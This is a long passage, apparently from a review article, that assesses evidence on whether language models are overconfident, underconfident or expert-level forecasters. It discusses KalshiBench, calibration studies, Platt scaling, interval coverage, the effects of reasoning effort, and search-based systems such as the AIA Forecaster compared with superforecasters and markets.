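| 50% to 70% | 92 | 62.1% | 41 | 23.1 |
| Below 50% | 1 | 3.0% | 0 | 0.0 |
| All | 300 | | 104 | 74.2 |

In the top row, for example, 75 right answers contribute 0.041² each and 29 wrong ones contribute 0.959² each, for a total of 26.8. (The single number below 50 was 3%, for an event that didn't happen. The table treats it as a 3% chance of yes, but it hardly matters.)

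Dividing 74.2 by 300 gives a Brier score of about 0.247. Nel also reports that GPT-5.2's average confidence when it was wrong was 76.9%, and using this figure instead of the error rates gives 0.246. A further check, which treats each group's confidence as the probability of a yes, gives 0.430, very close to the published 0.433.

The skill score rises from −0.80 to about −0.03, which is far too close to zero to establish, with 300 questions, that the forecasts do worse than the base rate. The ECE falls from 0.395 to about 0.15, not far from Claude's 0.120.

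GPT-5.2 was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 65%. When it was about 96% confident, it was right about 72% of the time. Replacing its confidence in each row with the share of answers it got right in that row would have improved its score to about 0.22, which beats the base rate. That correction uses hindsight, but it suggests that GPT-5.2's answers contained some information and that it would have slightly beaten the base rate had it not been overconfident.

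### The other four models

The same repair doesn't work cleanly for the three open-weight models, because they seem to have mixed the two scales. DeepSeek answered "no" 204 times but gave only 42 numbers below 50. The figures were 211 and 70 for Kimi, and 228 and 117 for Qwen3. Each model must therefore have given more than 100 "no" answers with a number of 50 or higher, which presumably meant confidence in "no", whereas a "no" with a 10 probably meant a 10% chance of yes.

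Separating these cases requires the answer and the number for every question, but the paper publishes only totals. A rough correction is to assume that the answer always shows which side the model favoured, so that a "no" with either 90 or 10 means 90% confidence in "no". The published averages then imply Brier scores of about 0.22 for DeepSeek, 0.23 for Kimi and 0.26 for Qwen3, compared with 0.24 for the base rate. The assumption may be wrong for some replies, such as a "yes" with a 20, so these figures are much less reliable than GPT-5.2's, but they show that the published deficits of more than 40% could also be mostly an artefact.

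Claude seems to have followed the prompt, since it gave 191 "no" answers and 177 numbers below 50, so its results are KalshiBench's best evidence of overconfidence. Events that it gave an average chance of 5% happened 19% of the time, and events that it gave 95% happened 70% of the time. These groups contain only 36 and 20 questions, and a few misread replies could explain part of the gaps. Claude was also the only model that beat the base rate.

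Nel does not appear to have published a correction. All 15 models in Douven's study did worse than the base rate, but KalshiBench doesn't show that the leading models of late 2025 did much worse than it.

### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

Findings about a model's confidence in its answers may not apply to its forecasts of events, even when that confidence is correctly converted into the probability of an event. Most research on models' confidence uses questions that already have an answer, such as exam questions. A model with enough information could answer all of these correctly, so its calibration on them depends on how well its confidence reflects the gaps in its knowledge. The outcome of next month's election is uncertain even given everything that can be known today. A model could therefore be well calibrated on exam questions and still misjudge how often polls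 are wrong, or the reverse.

Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before they were played. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For each match, a model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and separately rated its overall confidence in the forecast from 0 to 1.

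The probabilities showed no consistent bias. Schröder and colleagues averaged the seven models' probabilities before drawing the calibration curves. Averaging can hide overconfidence in individual models, but it probably hid little here because the models' probabilities were almost the same, with an average correlation of 0.94. But with only 104 matches, moderate miscalibration could have gone unnoticed.

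The confidence ratings helped distinguish more accurate forecasts from less accurate ones. The outcome the model thought most likely happened 50% of the time in the group of forecasts with the lowest ratings and 73% of the time in the group with the highest. But a rating of 0.8 didn't mean an 80% chance of being right, so treating the ratings as probabilities would have produced a misleading calibration curve.

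Asking a model for an answer before asking for a probability may also raise the probability it gives. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models exam questions with proposed answers and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. Six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were, on average, 18 percentage points more confident in the same answers when these appeared to be their own. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 11 points.

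The researchers asked for the model's confidence in each of the four options for every question. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. When the researchers presented the options as the model's own answers, the total averaged between about 200% and 315%, depending on how they asked for confidence. When they presented the options as the user's answers, the total averaged between 135% and 243%.

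KalshiBench asked models for an answer before a probability, so this effect may explain some of GPT-5.2's 15-point overconfidence, though Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't test forecasts.

### Overconfidence in factual answers

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models were on average 88% confident in their answers but right 79% of the time. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions covered general knowledge, science, reading comprehension, logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and spotting false answers.

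The models' calibration varied greatly with the difficulty of the questions. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles, which they got right 59% of the time, but almost all were underconfident on the easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy does between hard and easy questions. The 9-point average gap therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the researchers included.

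Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US actuarial tables supply the true probability for any guess. On average, the models gave a 34% chance that their guess was within one year, when the true probability was 10%. They gave an 81% chance that it was within 20 years, when the true probability was 92%.

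LifeEval is closer to forecasting than a trivia quiz is, because nobody can know when a particular person will die. The five models marketed as reasoning models were well calibrated on it, with an average confidence of 53.5% against a true probability of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 66.5% against a true probability of 52.8%. So not all 2025 models were overconfident about uncertain quantities, although the actuarial tables may have been in their training data.

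Later models also did better in ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*. They put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The questions tested spatial reasoning, arithmetic and recall of particular words in books, and one group was practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They scored each model's confidence in its own answer with the Brier formula:

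| Model | Correct answers | Brier score | Score for always stating its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

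The last five models in the table had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the random baseline. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence would get this score. The baseline is a poor comparison, because a guesser can get a low Brier score by accurately stating low confidence. A model that is right 67% of the time and always says 67% gets a worse score, 0.220, even though it is perfectly calibrated and much more useful.

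The last column gives a fairer baseline, which is calculated from each model's accuracy and plays the same role as the base rate does for forecasts. Of the five models, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than this baseline. The two best models beat it easily, and Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. The Brier score improved with each Opus version tested, from 0.191 for 4.1 to 0.149 for 4.5 and 0.103 for 4.6.

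### Intervals that are too narrow

The best evidence of overconfidence about future events comes from numerical forecasts. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for a range that should contain the true figure with 90% probability. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the true figures should fall inside its ranges. This format avoids KalshiBench's problem because the percentage applies to a range, not to a "yes" or "no" answer.

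The 1,000 questions came from news articles and resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. One was about the size of the year's shortfall in the world's silver supply. In the main test, models could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 any number of times before answering.

None of the 11 models reached 90%:

| Model | True figures inside the 90% range |
|---|---|
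| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Outcomes that should have happened 10% of the time happened about 21% to 39% of the time, so the models were overconfident about events, not only about their answers. With 1,000 questions, chance accounts for only two or three percentage points of these gaps.

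Most models' ranges contained over 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but under 65% of those above 100,000. The models adjusted somewhat to difficulty, giving wider ranges when their central estimates were further off. They also widened their ranges when Qin and Andriushchenko asked for 95% coverage instead of 80% or 90%, but coverage still fell short, and by more at higher targets. When the prompt named no percentage, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%.

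A model can get high coverage just by giving very wide ranges, so Qin and Andriushchenko also used an interval score (lower is better), which adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the true figure to the nearest end of the range. They computed the score on logarithms so that questions about millions didn't dominate questions about percentages. GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score than GPT-5.4 despite slightly lower coverage, because its ranges were more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were fairly wide but still missed the true figure nearly a third of the time.

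Some of the shortfall may instead come from flawed questions. A program generated the questions from articles, and any with an ambiguous definition or a wrong answer would lower every model's coverage. But some questions were easier than real forecasts, which should have raised coverage. One example in the paper is a question about the number of confirmed deaths in the June 2025 Air India crash, which newspapers had reported before the search archive ended.

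Other studies found that models' intervals are also too narrow when they estimate facts instead of forecasting. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested rough estimates of quantities and found that, as the requested confidence increased, the share of intervals containing the true value often stopped rising well below the target. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), which included questions about health statistics, 95% intervals contained between 9% and 44% of the true values. Widening the intervals according to the models' errors on other questions brought that share close to 95% in most cases.

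This evidence supports the claim that models are overconfident, at least about quantities. It can't show that they do worse than the base rate, because none of these interval results compares the models with a base-rate forecaster. A model whose ranges are too narrow may still forecast the silver market much better than the base rate does.

### Whether longer reasoning makes calibration worse

KalshiBench is weak evidence for Nel's claim about reasoning. The claim rests mainly on GPT-5.2's score, and the mismatch between the model's answers and its numbers explains most of that score. Nel also compared models from different companies, which differ in much more than how long they reason. A better test varies how much a single model reasons.

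Qin and Andriushchenko tested four models at different levels of reasoning effort, giving them background information but no search tool. Claude Opus 4.5's 90% ranges contained the correct answer 65% of the time at low effort and 73% at high effort. This coverage rose from 70% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 63% to 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1's coverage peaked at 78% at medium effort and fell to 76% at high effort.

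In the multiple-choice test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that the confidence GPT-5 expressed in words was better calibrated when it reasoned for about 1,000 tokens per question than when it didn't reason.

Two studies suggest that more reasoning can worsen calibration. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, and found that longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort, and found that calibration error rose from low to high effort by 7 percentage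 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. But any increase in confidence on these questions counts as worse calibration, whereas the same increase on questions the models got right would have improved it, so this comparison can't show the overall effect.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found no significant change in coverage as reasoning effort increased when it pooled results across models. Using some reasoning seems to help more often than it hurts, but the gains often shrink or reverse at the highest effort settings. None of these studies varied reasoning effort on yes-or-no forecasts of future events, so Nel's claim remains untested on the kind of question that prompted it.

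## The view that models know more than their stated probabilities show

A third view is that models are too cautious, avoiding probabilities near 0 and 1 even when the evidence supports them. If so, their forecasts contain more information than their stated probabilities show, and a simple correction should recover it. Such corrections often improve models' scores, sometimes enough to beat the base rate. But they also improve forecasts that are overconfident or generally too high, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was too cautious.

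### Forecasts that stay near the middle

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early forecasting system with a search tool. A model wrote search queries for each question, GPT-3.5 summarized the news articles, and versions of GPT-4 made several forecasts from the summaries. The system then took a trimmed mean of the forecasts, which limits the influence of outliers.

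Halawi and colleagues tested a forecasting system on 914 questions that opened after 1 June 2023. Its Brier score was 0.179, worse than the 0.149 of the human crowd on the forecasting websites. Where the crowd gave between 30% and 70%, the two scored about the same (0.238 for the system and 0.240 for the crowd). Nearly all of the gap came from the other half of the forecasts, where the crowd was more certain and the published averages imply scores of roughly 0.12 for the system and 0.05 for the crowd. The system rarely gave very low probabilities, and Halawi and colleagues suggested that safety training had made the models hedge.

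Metaculus found something similar in 2024 when it compared bots with professional forecasters. The professionals sometimes gave probabilities below 2% or above 90%, while the bots' forecasts stayed closer to 50%.

Neither comparison establishes underconfidence, because a forecaster who knows less should give more moderate probabilities. Someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of days should say 30%, while a meteorologist with a radar image might say 95%, and both can be perfectly calibrated. Showing underconfidence therefore requires comparing a forecaster's probabilities with outcomes, not with another forecaster's probabilities. The 2024 system was almost as well calibrated as the crowd, but it picked the right side of 50% less often (71.5% of the time against 77.0%), so missing information explains at least part of its deficit.

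### How Platt scaling works

Platt scaling is the usual way to make that comparison and correct the forecasts at the same time. It changes each probability according to the formula

new log-odds = intercept + slope × old log-odds

Take a forecast of 70% and a slope of 1.73, with an intercept of zero:

1. The odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, and their natural logarithm is 0.847.
2. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.47.
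3. Adding the intercept leaves it at 1.47.
4. Converting back, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.47) gives a new probability of 81%.

| Stated probability | Slope 1.73 | Slope 1.73, intercept −0.5 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1% | 25% |
| 30% | 19% | 12% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 70% | 81% | 72% | 60% |
| 90% | 98% | 96% | 75% |

A slope above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a slope below 1 pulls them towards it. The intercept moves every forecast in the same direction, which corrects a general lean towards yes or no. Researchers fit both numbers to past forecasts and their outcomes. The fitted slope is the calibration slope described earlier, so a value above 1 is a sign of underconfidence.

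Moving forecasts closer to 0% or 100% is risky. Raising a forecast from 70% to 81% reduces the squared error from 0.09 to 0.035 if the event happens but increases it from 0.49 to 0.66 if it doesn't. The change lowers the average squared error only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUC does not change. Any improvement comes from adjusting the probabilities, not from better distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

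### Recalibrated bots

In *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary from May of that year, Metaculus reports that recalibrating bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025 with Platt scaling improved their average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Chance alone would produce gains this large less than one time in a thousand. If half the yes-or-no questions resolved yes, a gain of 0.016 equals about six percentage points of skill.

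The gain shows that the bots were miscalibrated, but not whether they were underconfident or overconfident. If they had been overconfident, Platt scaling would also have improved their scores by fitting a slope below 1.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) conclude that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious", and suggest that a model will often give a probability of 60% when the true probability is 85%. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs OpenAI's o3 model (released in 2025) several times with a search tool and combines the results.

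Alur and colleagues' main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, with questions posed as of 21 July 2024. Averaging the system's runs gave a Brier score of 0.1140, and Platt scaling with a slope of √3 (about 1.73) improved it to 0.1076. They took this slope from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts rather than tuning it to the questions. When they instead fitted the correction to the older questions that Halawi and colleagues had published, the score improved to 0.1104, a little over half as much. The best slope in hindsight was 2.27, which turns 70% into 87%.

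The largest gains came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. Very confident forecasts had little room to improve, since moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% reduces the squared error by only 0.000024. Even if models avoid extreme values, a forecast of 97% that should be 99% barely worsens the Brier score. Most of the loss in score from caution comes from forecasts such as 65% that should be 80%.

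The paper also quotes two pieces of o3's reasoning as examples of hedging, but they are weak examples. In one, the model forecast whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. It estimated that the index had historically risen in about 61% of months, listed some risks, and lowered its forecast from 62% to 60%. In the other, it forecast whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle in August 2024. It lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% "to hedge" against small unknowns, including the tendency of swimmers to break records at major meets. Some extra caution was reasonable because the Paris Olympics took place in that period. Both events happened, but the 60% forecast is hard to call a mistake because it was so close to the historical rate.

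### Why averages come out too moderate

Alur and colleagues tried the same correction on superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, using the median of their forecasts for each question. The best slope was 1.72. Superforecasters haven't had the safety training that supposedly makes models hedge, so a slope well above 1 can have another cause.

Averaging is one reason a combined forecast can be too moderate. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone investigates. Two forecasters each find a separate clue, and each clue is three times as likely to turn up if the event will happen as if it won't. Each forecaster correctly says 75%. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. The average of the two forecasts is still 75%, which is too moderate even though both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

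In log-odds, the right answer is the sum of the two forecasts. The average is half that sum, so a slope of 2 corrects it. If both forecasters had found the same clue, 75% would have been right and the slope should have been 1. Real forecasters share some of their evidence, so the best slope is between 1 and 2.

Runs of one model share the same training but search differently, so each may find evidence that the others miss. Averaging their probabilities instead of their log-odds also makes the combined forecast more moderate. If one run gives 70% and another gives 99%, the average probability is 84.5%, whereas averaging the log-odds gives 94%. The slope of 2.27 therefore doesn't measure how cautious o3 is in a single reply. A slope fitted to single replies would be a better test.

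A model's single replies can be overconfident even when the average of ten is underconfident. A model often gives a different number when asked the same question again, so an unusually high or low reply is partly due to chance. Events therefore happen less often than the highest replies imply and more often than the lowest ones imply, which is overconfidence. This may partly explain why Alur and colleagues found underconfidence while tests of single replies, such as KalshiBench, found overconfidence.

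### Recalibration and the base rate

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of whether recalibration can help models beat the base rate in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*. They asked seven models for probabilities on 1,614 Polymarket and Metaculus questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. They fitted Platt scaling to 1,917 questions that had resolved between April and July 2025, so the correction used only outcomes known before the test questions resolved.

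Of the test questions, 83% resolved no, so the base-rate forecaster scores 0.17 × 0.83, or 0.141. The skill scores below use that figure as the baseline.

| Model | Brier score, as stated | Brier score, after Platt scaling | Skill score, as stated | Skill score, after Platt scaling | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | −3% | 9% | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | −11% | 1% | 0.655 |
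| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | −12% | −1% | 0.661 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.169 | 0.144 | −20% | −2% | 0.639 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.170 | 0.145 | −20% | −3% | 0.621 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.174 | 0.138 | −23% | 2% | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | −31% | −7% | 0.633 |

All seven models' stated probabilities scored worse than the base rate. After Platt scaling, three models scored better than the base rate, but only Claude Sonnet 4 did so clearly. The base rate of 83% is rounded, so its exact score could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.144, and the larger Llama and Qwen2.5 models scored too close to that range to be distinguished from it.

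The unchanged AUC confirms that Claude's forecasts already ranked the questions well enough to beat the base rate. However, about 0.005 of Claude's 0.017 gain from Platt scaling only brought it level with a forecast of 17% on every question, which requires no model. The other 0.012 came from Claude's ability to rank the questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the corresponding figures were 0.016 and 0.002, so most of its gain came from adjusting its forecasts to the low share of earlier questions that resolved yes.

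This study supports the claim that models' forecasts contain more information than their scores suggest, but not the claim that they are underconfident. Dai and colleagues describe the stated forecasts as overconfident, and their calibration curves show the same. They don't report a fitted slope, and it would not be comparable with the other slopes anyway, because they applied the logistic curve to the probabilities instead of to their log-odds.

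Still, the published accuracy figures suggest which way the correction moved the forecasts. A slope with no intercept never moves a forecast across 50%, so it can't change how often the model picks the right side. After Platt scaling, Claude's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about 45 more questions, so some forecasts must have crossed 50%. Most of them probably crossed downwards, since always answering no would be right 83% of the time. The models' main fault seems to have been that their probabilities were generally too high, which is neither underconfidence nor overconfidence.

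Averaging repeated replies also recovered information that Platt scaling can't. Averaging ten replies per question improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143 and raised its AUC from 0.661 to 0.700. A single stated probability is a noisy measure of what the model can infer about a question, and averaging removes some of the noise.

### The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

Platt scaling adjusts every forecast of 30% in the same way, whatever the question. Dai and colleagues' Beta-Bernoulli calibrator also uses the text of the question. It is a small language model, based on Llama-3.2-1B, that takes this text and another model's forecast and returns a distribution of plausible probabilities instead of a single number.

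A Beta distribution describes such a spread as a curve over the range from 0 to 1, with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α ÷ (α + β), is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is. The calibrator mixes five Beta distributions so that it can represent divided opinion, such as peaks near both 20% and 70%.

Outcomes alone can't determine the width of the calibrator's distribution. Beta distributions with parameters 3 and 2 and with parameters 30 and 20 both have a mean of 60%, but the second is much narrower. Each question has only one outcome, and the training penalty for it depends only on the mean, so both distributions receive the same penalty. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the calibrator on human forecasts as well. For Metaculus questions, they used the spread of different users' forecasts. Polymarket has only one price at a time, so they used the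 spread of prices over the life of the market.

With Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts as input, the calibrator scored 0.125, compared with 0.129 for Platt scaling and 0.146 for the stated forecasts. Simple recalibration thus achieved about four fifths of the improvement. The calibrator also raised the AUC from 0.723 to 0.742, so it added some information of its own. Without an initial forecast, however, it scored 0.140, about the same as the base rate.

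Errors were larger on questions where the calibrator gave a wider spread, but the original models' confidence ratings had no consistent relation to their errors.

The human crowd scored 0.061, far better than any model with any correction. But its average included late market prices, from when the outcome may have been nearly clear, so the comparison probably overstates the crowd's advantage.

### One correction for all questions

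A correction fitted to one set of questions can make forecasts worse on another. Dai and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, then applied it to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. Qwen3-32B's Brier score worsened from 0.238 to 0.251, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.148. The likely reason is that the base rates differ. A correction learned where few questions resolve yes lowers most forecasts, which makes them less accurate where yes is common. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, which takes the question into account, still improved the Brier score to 0.228.

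The two-clue example shows why the base rate matters. Suppose the event now starts with a 10% chance, and each forecaster's clue raises it to 30%. Someone with both clues would say 62%. Applying a slope of 2 with no intercept to the average forecast of 30% lowers it to 16%, when it should rise, because the slope pushes forecasts away from 50% rather than away from the 10% base rate. Adding an intercept of 2.2 corrects the forecast to 62%, but that intercept is right only for questions with a base rate of 10%.

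*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) deals with this by fitting a separate intercept for each source of questions. The paper describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, a system built mainly on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system works in up to ten steps, most of them searches or data lookups. At each step, the model updates a short record of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and open questions. The system makes five independent attempts at each question and averages their log-odds before calibration.

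The sources in ForecastBench range from prediction markets to data series such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia tables. Murphy found that a single correction for all sources pulled extreme forecasts that had been right toward 50%. Suppose one source has questions about whether long-standing sports records will fall, and the system correctly gives each a 3% chance. Another has questions about share prices, where the system's forecasts are too extreme and need a slope of 0.5. If the correction is fitted mostly to the share-price questions, it turns 3% into 15% and adds 0.014 to the average Brier score on the sports questions. Giving the sports source its own intercept of −1.74 restores the 3% while keeping the same slope for both sources. Murphy also penalized large differences between intercepts, so that the intercept for a source with few questions stays close to the others.

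On 400 questions from October and November 2025, Murphy found that separate intercepts did better than a single correction in every version tested. The abstract lists this calibration among the components that bring significant gains, but in the detailed results neither kind of calibration made a significant difference to the full system. Calibration helped most in a version without search that was given the usual rate of yes for each type of data question, improving its Brier score on those questions from about 0.23 to 0.19. Without those rates, the same model scored about 0.16 before any calibration, so the correction undid only part of the harm from adding them.

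If models were strongly and generally underconfident, calibration should have helped the full system noticeably. Averaging log-odds may have moderated the forecasts less than averaging probabilities would have, and a newer model may also have given better-calibrated numbers to begin with.

### Evidence against a general bias

Before calibration, Murphy's system can shrink the average of its five attempts towards 50% by a factor fitted to other questions. Shrinking improved the score on 113 questions from Metaculus's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025, which suggests the forecasts were overconfident, the opposite of what the underconfidence view predicts. On ForecastBench, no shrinkage worked best. The factor could not exceed 1, so the procedure could not have found on either set that forecasts should move away from 50%.

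LLM-SoccerArena, the World Cup test described earlier, also found no consistent bias. Schröder and colleagues collected 8,736 match forecasts, with and without web search and at three times before each match. Their calibration curves used the average of the models' probabilities. Averaging tends to make forecasts too moderate, so the curves should have exaggerated any underconfidence, but they showed no consistent underconfidence. The exaggeration was probably slight, because the models had little separate evidence to combine. Averaging all seven improved on a typical model by only 0.0047 on a three-outcome version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2.

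The comparison with bookmakers also suggests that models know little more than their stated probabilities show. With web search, two hours before kickoff, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.497 on that scale, and the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498. If Gemini's stated probabilities had been much too cautious, correcting them would have put it well ahead of the betting market, which is possible but unlikely.

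However, football is a poor test of whether models avoid extreme probabilities, because few matches justify a forecast of 2% or 98%. Halawi and colleagues suspected a kind of underconfidence that would show up mainly on questions with a nearly certain answer.

### Proposed causes

The most common explanation for hedging is preference training, in which people or other models rate a model's answers and the model is then trained to give answers like the highly rated ones. Raters may prefer a cautious answer to a bold one that could be wrong. Alur and colleagues call this a likely cause, and Halawi and colleagues offered a similar hypothesis about safety training, but neither team tested it. Researchers could test it by asking the same model the same questions before and after preference training and comparing the calibration slopes. The 2024 comparison of bots with professionals can't replace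 this test, because no entrant was known to have used a model without preference training.

Two findings count against preference training as a general explanation. The superforecasters' median needed nearly the same slope that Alur and colleagues applied to their system. Dai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.3-70B gave overconfident forecasts, even though both have been through preference training.

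Listing risks and unknowns before giving a probability may also pull a model's forecast towards the middle, as it seems to have done by a point or two in the o3 examples. None of these studies tested this by removing or changing the reasoning, and one result is evidence against it. Dai and colleagues had models write out their reasoning and then answer yes or no, and they calculated a forecast from the probabilities the model assigned to those two words. For Llama-3.3-70B, this gave a Brier score of 0.265, much worse than the 0.157 for its stated probabilities, although the AUC was almost the same. They attribute the difference to the written reasoning, which often pushed the model towards near-certainty in one answer.

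Schröder and colleagues asked the models to give either a scoreline first or probabilities first, and the average Brier score differed by less than 0.001 between the two orders. They did not test whether telling the models to be bolder or more careful would have made a difference.

Scoring can also encourage caution, though not in forecasters who only want the best expected Brier score, since they get it by giving honest probabilities. In a tournament, one near-certain forecast on a misread question can wipe out a bot's gains for the season. Some bots, for example, mistook a question that was still open for one already settled. According to Metaculus, 38% of the winning bot makers in its autumn 2025 tournament limited how high or low their bots' forecasts could go, and among the winners, those who did so tended to score better (a correlation of 0.48).

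A limit of this kind deliberately makes a bot underconfident whenever an extreme forecast would have been right. It is also evidence that the underlying model is overconfident, because a limit would not help if the model's most extreme forecasts were reliable. A bot can have both faults if its ordinary forecasts are too moderate and a few near-certain ones are badly wrong. A single slope can't correct both, because it makes all the forecasts more extreme or all of them more moderate.

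## The view that models with search now match expert forecasters

The most favourable view is that language models with access to current news forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. Unlike the bare models in most of the tests above, these systems search for news, answer each question several times, combine the answers and often recalibrate the result. In two tournaments in 2026, a team of such systems scored so close to a team of professional forecasters that the difference could be chance. The evidence that these systems match superforecasters is weaker, because it relies on human forecasts from July 2024.

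### How the AIA Forecaster works

The AIA Forecaster, the Bridgewater system described earlier, answers a question in four steps:

1. Ten agents (separate runs of the model) research the question independently. Each decides what to search for and can use what it finds to choose its next search.
2. Each agent gives a probability, and the system averages the ten.
3. A supervisor agent reads the others' reasoning, looks for disagreements and searches for facts that would settle them, such as how often similar events have happened. It then gives its own forecast, which replaces the average only if the supervisor is highly confident in the change.
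4. Platt scaling moves the result away from 50%.

Alur and colleagues tested these steps on the 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024. A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182. Averaging ten runs improved it to 0.1140, and the supervisor improved it to 0.1125. But the full system scored 0.1076, no better than the score given earlier for the plain average with Platt scaling, so it is unclear whether the supervisor improved the final forecasts.

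The supervisor helped only when it could run its own searches. It scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, when it had to reason from the ten forecasts to a better one without searching, and 0.1191 when it had to pick the best of the ten. Alur and colleagues found that models asked to combine forecasts this way gave too much weight to outliers.

### How much search helped

To isolate the effect of search, Alur and colleagues removed the supervisor and Platt scaling and compared two search services. They tested "fixed" versions, in which the model wrote three queries in advance, and "adaptive" versions, in which it could follow up on what it found.

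| Search | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1230 |
| Service B, fixed | 0.1217 |
| Service B, adaptive | 0.1182 |
| Service A, fixed | 0.1174 |
| Service A, adaptive | 0.1140 |

The weakest search barely helped, which may be why some earlier studies found no benefit from search. Even the best search improved the score by only 0.009.

Search mattered far more in a live test. Every night for a week in August 2025, the system forecast 250 randomly chosen questions from open prediction markets, without seeing their prices. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. The system scored 0.1002 on them with search and 0.3609 without it, which is much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

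The age of the model's knowledge probably explains part of the difference between the two tests. OpenAI lists o3's knowledge cutoff as 31 May 2024. That was less than two months before the date of the ForecastBench questions, but more than a year before the live test. The 64 markets also closed within days of the forecasts, so recent news may have mattered more for them.

### Against superforecasters and markets

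| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (498) | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | |
| ForecastBench, later version (602) | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | |
| ForecastBench, market questions only (76) | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| Heavily traded markets (1,610) | 0.1258 | | 0.1106 |
| Live markets (64) | 0.1002 | | 0.1111 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the system is statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The first two rows aren't independent confirmations, because the superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024. In the third row, the system was given the market prices. Without them it scored 0.085, which is still better than the market prices scored.

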